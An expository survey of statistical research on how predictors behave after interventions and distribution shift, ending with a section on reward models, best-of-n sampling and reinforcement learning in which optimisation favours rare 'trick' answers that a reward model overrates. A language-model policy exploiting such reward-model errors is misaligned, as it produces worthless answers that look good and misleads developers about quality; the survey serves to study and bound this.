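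The paper treats values of ζ between 0 and 1 as the most relevant in practice. When there are many inputs, unrelated β and Γ are nearly at right angles, which puts ζ in that range.

Even the right penalty usually removes only part of the error, because with uncorrelated inputs it shrinks the coefficient vector without changing its direction. Suppose the shop buys online advertising, which works, and print advertising, which has no effect but rises with demand. The historical coefficients are 1 and 1, and the true ones are 1 and 0. The best ridge fit halves both historical coefficients. With unit noise, this lowers the risk after the intervention from 3 to 2.5, compared with 2 for the causal predictor.

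The penalty is much easier to choose with a second source of data. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) uses two environments with different data distributions, and varies a penalty to move between the predictor with the lowest average risk and one determined by the differences between the environments. Researchers can then choose the penalty by cross-validation for a stated range of new environments. Methods that look for invariant predictors use the same kind of data.

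### Janzing's bound

Janzing also bounds the gap for nonlinear predictors. The outcome must be the sum of a part that depends on the inputs and a linear combination of ℓ hidden sources, which may affect the inputs in any way. The weights in that combination must point in a random direction. Then, for every predictor f in a class,

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + 2b·sqrt(tVk/ℓ).

V is the variance that the hidden sources add to the outcome, and b limits the standard deviation of the difference between f and the true effect of the inputs. The number k is one more than the number of independent ways in which predictors in the class can correlate with the hidden sources. For linear predictors with d inputs, k is at most d + 1. The constant t can be any number above 1, and the bound fails with probability at most exp(−k(t − 1 − ln t)/2). (The printed theorem leaves out the factor 2 and gives the failure probability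 as the probability of success.)

With ten inputs, 1,000 hidden sources, V = b = 1 and t = 3, the intervention adds at most 0.36 to the risk with 99.3% probability. A simple class of predictors can't fit a pattern spread across so many sources, so the hidden contribution looks like noise both before and after the intervention. With a single hidden source, as in the shop, the bound is above 2.8, which is too loose to be useful when the actual increase is 2.

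Janzing acknowledges that ℓ, k and b are unobserved and that the bound is mostly useful for qualitative insight. The assumption of a random direction is also hard to believe when people choose inputs for a reason. The clinic's doctors ordered tests for patients who reported contact, because contact makes infection more likely, so the hidden cause of the input was about as well aligned with the outcome as it could be.

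### Forecasts from a series' own past

In time series, a similar gap can appear without any hidden cause. *Causal Forecasting* (Vankadara, Faller and colleagues, 2021) studies linear forecasts of a series from its own past values. If today's value is always close to yesterday's, a model that uses the value from two days ago forecasts almost as well as one that uses yesterday's. Their accuracy clearly differs once somebody sets yesterday's value independently of the earlier values.

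For example, suppose each value in a series is 0.98 times the previous one plus noise, with an overall variance of 1. A model that predicts each value as 0.98 times the value two steps earlier has a mean squared error of 0.078. If an intervention replaces the previous value with an independent draw from the same distribution, the error rises to 1.96, about 25 times as much.

The paper proves that

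|R_Q − R_P| ≤ κ · (R_P − σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and κ is the condition number of the matrix of covariances between past values, meaning its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. In the example κ is 99, so the bound allows a gap of 3.8, about twice the actual one. The gap vanishes if the model has the true coefficients. Without hidden causes, a model that includes all the relevant past values approaches them as data accumulate, whereas more data takes the shop's regression to β + Γ instead of β. But κ grows without limit as a series gets close to instability, and a tiny excess risk on the record then guarantees very little.

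The team also simulated 10,000 series at each of several settings and trained on 100 time steps. Error after an intervention was often several times the historical error. Even so, cross-validation on the historical data chose penalties similar to those that predicted best after the intervention, including in a test with a mild hidden cause. This is some evidence against always adding a larger penalty, though the team advises against extending the result beyond its setting.

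### Bounds from how often people took an action

We don't need the linear model if the intervention sets a discrete action, such as ordering a test. Let a be the action, x the other recorded inputs, and e = P(a | x) the propensity, which is the share of similar past cases that received the action.

Imagine giving action a to every case with inputs x. A fraction e of them would have received it anyway, and their outcomes follow the recorded distribution P(y | a, x). The remaining 1 − e would have received something else, and their outcomes under a follow some unknown distribution R. Therefore

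P(y | do(a), x) = e · P(y | a, x) + (1 − e) · R(y).

Subtracting P(y | a, x) leaves (1 − e)(R − P). The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability of any event under them. It is at most 1, so the observed and interventional distributions differ by at most 1 − e. This bound doesn't require a model of the hidden causes, but it assumes that the action works the same way whether somebody sets it or it arises as before.

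In the clinic, e is 0.2 for testing and 0.8 for not testing. Half of the tested patients had an infection, so if the clinic tested everyone, the infection rate could be anywhere from 10% (0.2 × 50%) to 90% (10% + 80%). If it tested no one, the range would be 4% to 24%. The true rate is 14% in both cases.

The same calculation works for losses. From its old records alone, the clinic can conclude that the original predictor's risk under coin-toss testing will be between 0.144 and 0.234. The actual figure is 0.189. Even the lower limit is well above the historical score of 0.088, so the clinic would know in advance that the score was too optimistic. But it wouldn't know which predictor to use, because within these limits either the original or the constant 14% predictor could have the lower risk. To choose between them, the clinic would also have to use the fact that ordering a test doesn't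 infect anyone, which fixes both infection rates at 14%.

These bounds get looser as the action gets rarer. An action that 95% of similar patients already receive can shift the probability of any outcome by at most five points. If only 1% receive it, the shift could be as large as 99 points. This is a problem because interventions are often interesting when they make people do something they rarely did. For a continuous input such as an exact dose, the propensity of any single value is zero, so the bound is uninformative.

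Jung and Kang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, extend the idea to other measures of how much distributions differ. For example, in the mixture above, any outcome's interventional probability is at least e times its observed probability, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the observed distribution from the interventional one is at most −log e. Jung and Kang then search all distributions within that limit for the largest and smallest average outcome.

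When the outcome is bounded, using a divergence limit instead of the mixture itself makes the answer less precise. If the clinic tested everyone, the infection rate would be between 1% and 99% under the Kullback–Leibler limit, between 5% and 95% under a chi-square limit, and between 10% and 90% under the mixture. The mixture's range is never wider than the others because every mixture satisfies all of these limits.

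Jung and Kang's method can't in general give informative intervals for unbounded outcomes, although they say it does. The unknown distribution R could put its weight on arbitrarily large outcomes and the resulting mixture would still satisfy every limit, so the average has no upper bound. This is consistent with their own formulas, which contain a term that becomes infinite once outcomes pass a threshold. The intervals in their experiments did contain the true effects, both in simulations with heavy-tailed noise and on a partly simulated data set about infant health. But any finite sample has a largest outcome, and unseen outcomes could exceed it.

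### Bounds that use the spread of the loss

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Causal Regression*, use a chi-square divergence, much like the second bound for covariate shift. Suppose everyone were to receive action a. With the best setting of a tuning parameter, their bound is

risk if everyone gets a ≤ weighted loss among those who got a + σ·sqrt(Δ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the loss if everyone gets a, and

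Δ = E[(w(x) · P(a | x, u) / P(a) − 1)²].

The hidden causes are u, and w(x) are weights the developer chooses. In a randomised trial with equal weights, P(a | x, u) is the same for everyone, so Δ is zero and the observed loss is correct on average. Otherwise, Δ measures how far the record is from such a trial.

For untested patients in the clinic, Δ is 0.25 and σ is 0.312. If nobody got a test, the bound on the original predictor's risk would then be 0.0475 + 0.156 = 0.204, slightly tighter than the 0.219 from the mixture. The true value is 0.1285. But the clinic can't calculate Δ, because it never recorded contact.

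Csillag and colleagues therefore replace Δ with a larger quantity that developers can estimate:

Δ ≤ (2/P(a)²) · E[w(x)²(ν(x) − A)²] + 2E[(w(x)A/P(a) − 1)²],

where A is 1 for cases that received the action and 0 for the others, and ν(x) is any model's guess at the propensity. The finite-sample version adds terms for the richness of the model class and for the number of cases that received the action. More data shrinks those terms but not the contribution from Δ.

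The replacement can be very loose. In a fair 50/50 trial with equal weights and ν = 0.5, the true Δ is zero, but the formula gives 2 + 2 = 4. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, σ can be as large as 0.5, so the error term is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the bound excludes no possible value. The mixture would leave at most 0.5 of uncertainty. With equal weights and no information about the loss beyond its range, the mixture always gives the smaller error term.

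The computable version of the bound is useful when the loss varies little. On partly simulated data, the version using the true Δ was close to the actual loss both in a near-randomised trial and with strong hidden confounding. The computable version was looser, but still far tighter than an earlier bound that was too large by several orders of magnitude.

The team also compared models that estimate the effect of sex on the progression of Parkinson's disease, using patients' voice recordings. Two random-forest methods had the lowest observed loss. With the bounds added, they performed about as well as gradient-boosting methods and still better than linear ones. This comparison assumes that the variance of the loss is below 0.00001. The observed variance was at most a tenth of that limit, but the assumption also covers outcomes that nobody observed. If the true variance were 100 times the limit,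 the error term would be ten times as large.

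## Whether the higher-scoring predictor still wins after an intervention

A developer choosing between two predictors only needs to know which will have the smaller risk. In the shop example, the regression with the better score on recorded data did worse than the other once the shop advertised at random. For such cases, statisticians who study causal inference have developed methods that produce predictors with somewhat worse historical scores but risks that change less under intervention. Machine-learning researchers, however, have tested thousands of models on shifted data and found that the ones with better historical scores usually still perform better. The two groups disagree mostly because they study different kinds of change.

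### Relations that hold in every environment

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give a simplified example about skin cancer. The outcome y has two causes, x₁ and x₂, and two symptoms, x₃ and x₄:

y = x₁ + x₂ + noise

x₃ = y + noise

x₄ = y + noise

The causes and the noise terms are all independent with variance 1. In deployment, something adds t to x₁, x₂ and x₃ but leaves the equation for x₄ alone. For linear predictors fitted to plenty of recorded data, the risks are:

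| Inputs used | Recorded risk | Risk after the shift | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and x₄ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 2 + t² | 3 | 11 |

The predictor with all four inputs has the best recorded score and still performs best until t reaches about 1.22. The predictors in the second and third rows are invariant, because their errors have the same distribution for every t. An invariant predictor can use inputs that aren't causes, such as the symptom x₄. Adding x₄ halves the risk, and this is safe as long as the intervention doesn't change how the disease produces that symptom.

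Developers rarely know the equations. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) proposed searching for invariant predictors with data from several environments, such as different experiments. The method fits a model to each subset of the inputs, tests whether the model's errors look alike in every environment, and keeps the subsets that pass. If no environment changes the equation for y, the set of true causes passes with high probability. An input that belongs to every subset that passes is therefore very likely a cause.

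The test covers only changes that occur in the recorded environments. Suppose two environments differ only in x₁. Every subset that includes x₁ passes, so x₁ is the only input common to all the passing subsets, and the method returns x₁ alone. x₁ is a cause, but the predictor that uses only x₁ is the worst in the table both before and after the shift. Kostin and colleagues add that the method often returns no causes, for example when a hidden cause affects y.

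### Paying for protection with historical score

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed a method for cases between full invariance and none. They record the environment in a variable A, which they call the anchor. Let r = y − xᵀb be the error of a linear predictor with coefficients b, and let r̄(A) be its average error in environment A. With all variables centred, anchor regression chooses b to minimise

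E_P[(r − r̄(A))²] + γ · E_P[r̄(A)²].

The first term is the spread of the errors within environments, and the second is how much the average error varies between them. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises predictors whose average error depends on the environment.

Their main example has one input and a hidden cause H:

A := 1 or −1, by coin toss

H := noise

X := A + H + noise

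Y := X + 2H + noise

The noise terms have variance 1. A predictor with slope b has an average error of (1 − b)A in environment A. If an intervention replaces A with a fixed shift t, the average error becomes (1 − b)t, which adds t²(1 − b)² to the risk, and the spread around the average stays the same. The worst case over all shifts no larger than √γ therefore adds γ(1 − b)², the second term of the objective.

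Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove this equality for linear models with any number of inputs, even if the anchor also affects Y or H directly. The worst case covers interventions that push the variables in directions in which the recorded environments already differ, but up to √γ times as strongly. The developer has to choose γ by judging how strong future interventions will be.

| Predictor | Slope | Recorded risk | Risk at t = 3 | Risk at t = 5 |
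|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.67 | 3.67 | 7.22 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.76 | 6.06 |
| Causal slope | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each of the three predictors is the best in one column. Least squares beats anchor regression for shifts up to about 1.5 and the causal slope for shifts up to 2, twice the size of the recorded shifts.

The kind of intervention matters as well as its size. The shifts in the table are soft, so H still influences X. If somebody instead sets X independently of H, even with its old variance of 3, the causal slope has a lower risk than least squares, 5 compared with 6.33. Interventions on H favor least squares. In another example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, a shift in the hidden cause moves both X and Y, and the causal coefficient does worse than least squares at every size of shift. This is because a high X then indicates a high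 H, so the steeper least-squares slope captures some of H's effect on Y.

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* gives an example with two environments in which the estimated coefficients don't approach the causal ones, even as γ goes to infinity. With two environments, the penalty only compares two average errors, and many combinations of coefficients can make those equal.

The averages can also miss a difference between environments. Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Independent Instruments*, consider an input X = A·H + noise and an outcome Y = X + H + noise. The average of X is zero in every environment, so the anchor penalty is zero for every slope. But the spread of the errors varies with A unless the slope is 1, the causal value. Their method therefore penalises any dependence between the errors and A. They prove that it minimises worst-case risk when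 the shifts are strong enough, including for nonlinear predictors.

### When the record determines the safest predictor

Christiansen and colleagues study when a developer can use the record alone to find the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk. They assume that y is the sum of a causal function of the inputs and a hidden part, and that interventions change neither.

If at least one of the possible interventions makes the inputs independent of the hidden causes, as random advertising did in the shop, the causal function has the lowest possible risk under that intervention. It has the same risk under all the others, so no predictor can have a lower worst-case risk.

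If no intervention breaks the link with the hidden causes, another predictor may do better than the causal function, but only if the developer has described the interventions correctly. A predictor chosen for one set of interventions has a worst-case risk no higher than the causal function's on any subset of that set. On interventions outside the set, it can do worse than the causal function, as the least-squares slope in the table above does at t = 3.

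The developer also has to learn the causal function from the record. Christiansen and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough when interventions keep the inputs within their recorded range. First, the record must determine the causal function on that range, for instance through a variable that affects y only through the inputs. Second, the interventions must either all preserve how hidden causes affect the inputs or include at least one that removes that effect.

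The second condition rules out interventions that create a new dependence on the hidden causes. In one of the paper's examples, the intervention sets the input to a multiple of H. The scale of H cannot be determined from the record, so for any slope except the causal one, there are models that fit the record perfectly but put that slope's risk arbitrarily far above the best possible.

Outside the recorded range, the developer again has to assume something about how the function continues. Continuity alone gives no guarantee, but if the function is linear, or continues in a straight line beyond the data, the recorded data determine it everywhere. A limit K on its slope gives a partial guarantee, because two such curves that agree at the edge of the data differ by at most 2Kδ at distance δ. When all the interventions remove the influence of hidden causes, the worst-case risk is therefore within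 4K²δ² of the best possible. With K = 1 and inputs up to half a unit outside the range, the excess is at most 1.

An intervention can also push a variable earlier in the causal chain outside its recorded range. Suppose a company's budget determines its advertising, and the company sets a budget far larger than any on record. Even if sales depend linearly on advertising, the record doesn't show how much advertising such a budget would buy. Christiansen and colleagues show that if hidden causes affect both advertising and sales, every predictor except the causal one can then have an arbitrarily large excess.

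### A few labelled cases from deployment

These guarantees concern the worst case, but a developer faces one particular intervention and may be able to record some outcomes after it. Kostin and colleagues study how many of these outcomes are needed to choose well among predictors fitted to the old data. The number depends on the margin Δ, the difference in deployed risk between the best predictor and the second best.

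One procedure can provably choose among M candidates with about log(M)/Δ new labelled cases, if the best candidate is good and the old data are plentiful. The standard guarantee for picking the candidate with the lowest average loss on the new cases requires on the order of log(M)/Δ² cases. The procedure's guarantee also requires a minimum number of cases, roughly proportional to the number of inputs. The procedure first discards candidates that look clearly worse than a model fitted only to the new cases. It then combines the rest, drops those far from the combination, and repeats.

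No method can do much better, because with fewer than a constant times 1/Δ labelled cases, every method has an excess risk of at least Δ/8 on some problems, with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero.

In the skin cancer example, the margin between the predictor that uses all four inputs and the one that uses the best invariant set is 0.83 at t = 3 but 0.021 at t = 1.3. Choosing between them therefore takes about 40 times as many cases at the smaller shift. But a wrong choice there makes a difference of only 0.021, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large.

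*When few labeled target data suffice* (Ha and Chen, 2025) studies outcomes that cause the inputs, such as a disease that produces symptoms. A developer who uses only new data needs a number of labelled cases proportional to d, the number of inputs. If the intervention changes the system along only r dimensions, old data and unlabelled new data can determine most of the coefficients. The excess risk then falls from order d/n to order r/n, where n is the number of labelled new cases. For example, with 200 inputs and an intervention along three dimensions, the developer needs about 1/67 as many labelled cases, ignoring constants.

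This saving depends on knowing what kind of intervention took place. If the developer doesn't know, Ha and Chen suggest adapting several starting models, each suited to a different kind, and using a small labelled sample to choose among them. The penalty for considering more starting models grows only with the logarithm of their number.

### Accuracy on the line

Historical scores look more reliable in the large experiments on shifted test sets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from its training distribution and on data from a shifted distribution, and plotted the two against each other. Before fitting a line, they converted the accuracies to a probit scale, on which 50%, 84% and 97.7% become 0, 1 and 2.

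| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | New collection of similar photographs | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New collection of similar photographs | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same test photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
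| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

An R² of 1 would mean that the historical score determines the shifted accuracy exactly. R² is close to 1 in most of these tests, although accuracy usually falls. A later fit in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, by Baek, Jiang and colleagues, implies that a model with 90% accuracy drops to about 76% on the new CIFAR-10 collection, and one with 95% drops to about 84%. Longer training, more data and different settings mostly moved models along the same line.

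This is strong evidence that historical scores can rank models under changes like these, but weaker evidence about models with nearly equal scores, because the lines cover models from very poor to very good. Even with an R² of 0.99 over that range, models half a point apart could often switch order.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, models must detect tumours in tissue images, and the shifted test images come from a hospital that contributed no training data and stains and photographs tissue differently. Among models with 95% historical accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained after averaging over ten training runs, but strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced it.

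### Why the line holds, and what breaks it

To explain the pattern, Miller and colleagues use a model with two equally common classes whose inputs have means μ and −μ and standard deviation σ in each of d directions. The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ and σ with γσ, where Δ is a random direction. (This γ is a scale factor, not the anchor penalty.) For a linear classifier with weights θ,

shifted accuracy (probit) = (α/γ) · historical accuracy (probit) + (β/γσ) · θᵀΔ/|θ|.

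The first term is linear. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the second term is close to zero. With 100,000 inputs, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, a classifier with 95% historical accuracy has a 95% probability of scoring within about 0.1 percentage points of 87.5% after a random shift. But if the shift points directly against θ, accuracy falls to about 74%.

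The proof requires the shift to be independent of the classifiers. This assumption may be reasonable for a new collection of photographs, which nobody chose with the classifiers in mind. It is less reasonable for an intervention on a quantity that the predictor uses. For example, the coin toss in the clinic removed the association that gave the predictor its good score.

A shift can also weaken the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted inputs without targeting any particular model. When Miller and colleagues added random noise of equal variance to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was only 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

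Adding the same amount of noise to two classifiers' inputs can reverse their ranking. Suppose one classifier uses a feature with class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another uses a feature with class means of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Their accuracies are 84% and 98%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features lowers these to 76% and 58%, because the second feature's class means are close together and were easy to separate only while its spread was small. If the noise added to each feature instead matches that feature's original standard deviation, the accuracies are 76% and 92%, and the order stays the same.

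The line can even slope downwards, as it would in the shop for predictors between x and 2x. Baek and colleagues note that other researchers have observed negative correlations in experiments.

### Checking the line without labels

Baek and colleagues found a way to check for the line without recording outcomes in deployment. They measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer on historical inputs and on shifted inputs. Across eight shifts, agreement followed a straight line when accuracy did, usually with almost the same slope and intercept. For the satellite images, the slope was 0.954 for agreement and 0.952 for accuracy. For Camelyon17, both relationships were weak, with an R² of 0.23 for agreement and 0.26 for accuracy.

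When the linear trend held, agreement between networks predicted their accuracy on shifted data with an average error of at most two points. The match in slopes and intercepts didn't extend to other kinds of model, such as random forests.

This check can fail after an intervention because agreement between predictors depends only on the inputs. If the clinic instead picks patients to test at random, at the old 20% rate, any two predictors agree exactly as often as before, so the check would forecast no loss of accuracy. The check is better suited to changes in how the inputs look than to changes in what they indicate about the outcome.

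### Causal features in practice

Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt's *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024) compares models trained on all the available features with models trained only on those that plausibly cause the outcome. It covers 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, on subjects such as health, employment and education. On every task, the models with all the features were more accurate in both the original domain and a new one.

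Kostin and colleagues cite this comparison as one of several in which ordinary training beat causal methods on realistic benchmarks. They give two reasons. The available environments usually aren't varied enough to identify the invariant features, and those features may predict poorly even when researchers identify them. The skin cancer example shows the second problem. The predictor that uses only the two causes has three times the recorded risk of the one that uses all four inputs, and it becomes the better choice only when t exceeds about 2.45.

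I think the comparison is good evidence against dropping non-causal features by default, but it doesn't test what happens when someone intervenes on those features. A new domain can change many things slightly and leave most associations in place, so non-causal features can still improve predictions.

### Which benchmarks contain the right kind of intervention

Most of the tests behind the accuracy lines use data from new collections, places or dates. The artificial fog and noise are interventions on the images, but they don't target an association with the label. A benchmark can provide evidence about reversals only if it includes an intervention that changes an association the high-scoring predictor uses.

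Kostin and colleagues used two data sets with real interventions. The first comes from the Causal Chamber, a physical tunnel of lights and sensors whose parts researchers can change individually. They trained on three of its environments and tested on a new intervention. The second data set records the activity of ten genes in single cells, with and without interventions. The task was to predict one gene's activity from that of the other nine. No subset of the nine passed the test for invariance, so they fitted a model to each of the 512 possible subsets and used labelled cases from the new intervention to choose among them.

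Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, built an artificial data set, Windmill, whose cases are points on a windmill with curved blades. A hidden yes/no variable A determines the blade, and another, B, determines the distance from the centre. In the observational data B always equals A, so a network can predict A from the distance, which is easier than following the blades. The intervention sets B by coin toss, so the distance no longer predicts A.

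Of the 40,000 data points used to train the networks, 400 came from the intervention. Networks trained in the ordinary way predicted A with 99.97% accuracy on observational data but only 58.56% after the intervention, slightly less than the 60% from always guessing the more common value. A second version gave the 400 interventional points as much total weight as the other 39,600. Its accuracy was lower on observational data, at 93.24%, but higher after the intervention, at 68.65%.

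For a linear version of the problem, they show that ordinary training always puts some weight on B if the training data include observational cases and the direct measurement of A is noisy. Using B improves the average training score, so a predictor that ignores B can't have the best score.

Other methods didn't all face the same trade-off. With half the training points from the intervention, the accuracies were approximately:

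| Training method | Observational accuracy | Accuracy after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94% | 77% |
| GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group | 82% | 80% |
| RepLIn, with the interventional points given equal weight | 95% | 88% |

RepLIn is Sreekumar and Boddeti's own method. It penalises statistical dependence between the features the network uses for A and those it uses for B, but only on interventional points, where A and B are independent. Its observational score was almost the same as that of ordinary training, so a developer comparing only those scores would have had little reason to expect an 11-point difference after the intervention.

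## When the predictor is used to choose its own inputs

The interventions so far came from outside the predictor, as when a clinic changed its testing policy. But people often use the predictor's own scores to choose its inputs. A chemist scores thousands of molecules and makes only the top few, or a company trains a chatbot to write whatever a scoring model rates highly. Even if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same and the historical benchmark score accurately estimates the error on an average candidate, that estimate may not hold for the high-scoring candidates people use.

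### The winner's error

Suppose a laboratory has 100 candidate molecules, all with a true value of 0. A model predicts each value with an independent error of standard deviation 1, and the laboratory makes the molecule with the highest prediction. The highest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5, so the prediction for the chosen molecule is about 2.5 too high on average.

The model is as accurate over all 100 candidates as a held-out test would show, with errors that average zero and a mean squared error of 1. But the laboratory picked the candidate with the most favourable error, for which the mean squared error is about 6.5.

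Selection can still be worthwhile. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts about 3.5 for the winner, but its true value is about 1.8. That is still far better than a random pick, although about half of the predicted value was error. The laboratory could correct the predictions by halving them all, which wouldn't change the winner.

Halving works only if all the predictions are equally noisy. Suppose the 100 molecules are all worthless again, but the prediction errors for 50 of them have a standard deviation of 3. The winner then almost always comes from those 50, and its predicted value averages about 6.7. Selection therefore favours candidates that the model predicts less accurately.

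Choosing inputs by their predicted scores causes a covariate shift that systematically favors inputs the predictor overrates. In the peptide laboratory, the shift was toward inputs the predictor got wrong only because the laboratory happened to need more of them.

### Designing proteins

Protein engineers can't avoid the problem by staying with familiar inputs. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) explain in *Is novelty predictable?* that a protein with a property no known protein has must have an unfamiliar sequence, and models are least trustworthy on unfamiliar sequences. An engineer who trusts the model too far is "likely to design rubbish", but some extrapolation is necessary to find anything new.

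Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call the resulting shift feedback covariate shift. It has three steps:

1. The training data are independent draws from the historical distribution.
2. Those data determine a new distribution of inputs, by way of the fitted model and the design algorithm.
3. The designed input comes from the new distribution, and its outcome follows the same relation as before.

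When a predictor is used to choose designs, the deployed distribution depends on the training data, because different measurement noise in that data would have led to a different model and so to different designs. In ordinary covariate shift, there is no such dependence.

Their remedy is an interval around each forecast, built with conformal prediction. To get a 90% interval for a new input, the engineer tries every possible outcome y. For each y, she adds the new input, paired with y, to the data. Then, for each point in the data, she fits a model to all the other points and measures its error on that point. She keeps y in the interval if the error on the new point is no higher than the 90th percentile of all the errors. When the new input comes from the same distribution as the old ones, the interval contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time.

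A designed input doesn't come from the same distribution as the training data, so Fannjiang and colleagues weight each point's error by a density ratio. The numerator is how likely the design algorithm would have been to propose that point if trained on all the other points, including the new input paired with a trial outcome y. The weights therefore change with every point and every y. The engineer can compute them because she chose the design algorithm, and often the distribution of training sequences too. The 90% guarantee then holds for any model and any amount of data, as long as the algorithm never proposes sequences that have zero probability under the training distribution.

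The team tested this on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. An earlier experiment had measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations, so every possible design already had a measured value. In each trial, the team fitted a regression to 96, 192 or 384 random sequences, then drew one design with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), where a larger λ means stronger selection. Over 2,000 trials per setting, the intervals for blue brightness met the 90% coverage target, and the highest coverage was 92.4%, with 96 sequences and λ = 6.

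At that setting, however, many intervals were valid but uninformative because they spanned the whole range of possible brightness. For red brightness, predictions kept rising with λ, so an engineer looking only at them would have had no reason to stop at λ = 2. But beyond that value, the lower end of the interval became less likely to exceed the brightness of one of the parent proteins.

A second experiment used about 8.6 million labelled sequences of a viral shell protein that matters for gene therapy. This was enough data to hold out 10,000 sequences from training and build the intervals from those, which reduces the problem to ordinary covariate shift. Coverage was very close to 90% at every selection strength λ. From λ = 1 to λ = 4, the predicted quality of the designs rose while the intervals hardly widened, but at λ = 7 more than 17% of the designs had infinite intervals.

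These are good results for the method, but the 90% is an average over repetitions of the whole process, so it can be lower for an unusual protein. The experiments also drew every design from already measured sequences, which is an easier test than searching for new ones.

### Reward models and the best of n

Developers of language models use selection on a much larger scale. They collect comparisons in which people, or other models, say which of two answers to a prompt is better. They then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that the chance of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

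e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

A reward model's historical score is usually the share of held-out comparisons it ranks correctly. Developers then use the reward model in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly adjusts the language model, called the policy, to make high-reward answers more likely. Either way, the reward model ends up scoring answers that were selected or made more likely because it scores them highly.

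Suppose the true quality of answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a reward model judges it perfectly except when an answer contains a certain trick. One answer in 1,000 contains the trick, which makes the answer worthless but earns it the top reward. This reward model ranks 99.8% of random pairs of answers correctly.

| Answers sampled (n) | Chosen answers with the trick | Average true quality |
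|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

When the developer chooses among n draws, the average of any non-negative error grows at most n-fold. An answer with probability p in one draw appears among n draws with probability at most np, and the developer can choose it only if it appears. The density ratio is therefore at most n, and the n-fold limit follows from the earlier bound. At n = 100, the limit on tricks is 10%, just above the actual 9.5%.

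Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a bound on the shortfall in true quality compared with a good target policy. Up to constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, it is

C/n + sqrt(n · ε²),

where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on unselected answers. C measures coverage, and is small if the language model already gives the target policy's answers fairly often. More samples make it likelier that a good answer is among them, which shrinks C/n, but they also make it likelier that a badly overrated one is. The team constructed problems in which the shortfall really does grow like the second term.

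### Optimisation without a cap

Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit on the density ratio. Developers usually add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the original model. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this tilts the original distribution exponentially. The ideal penalised policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the density ratio can be as high as e²⁰, or about 485 million.

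Limiting the divergence itself does little to stop rare answers from becoming common. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that best-of-n has a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for n = 100. A policy with a lower divergence, 2.3, can still raise an answer's probability from one in a million to one in five, making it 200,000 times as common.

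How low a reward model's test error must be before the model is safe to optimise depends on the data distribution. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that if the expected test error is low enough, the trained policy has low regret even in the worst case, meaning that its true reward is close to the best achievable. But for any fixed test error, some realistic data distributions allow large regret. The researchers call this an error-regret mismatch, and show that similar problems persist under the kinds of penalty developers use.

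A simple case shows how both can be true. Suppose a prompt has finitely many possible answers, each with a probability of at least p in the recorded data, and the reward model's average absolute error is ε. A policy that always gives the top-rated answer can miss the best one only if the reward model overrates the chosen answer or underrates the best one. The policy's regret, meaning the reward it loses by missing the best answer, is at most the sum of these two errors. That sum is at most ε/p, since each error contributes to the average with a weight of at least p. If p is 1 in 1,000, an ε of 0.00001 keeps the regret to at most 0.01. But if a developer fixes ε first, there is always a distribution with some answer rarer than ε, and the reward model can be completely wrong about that answer.

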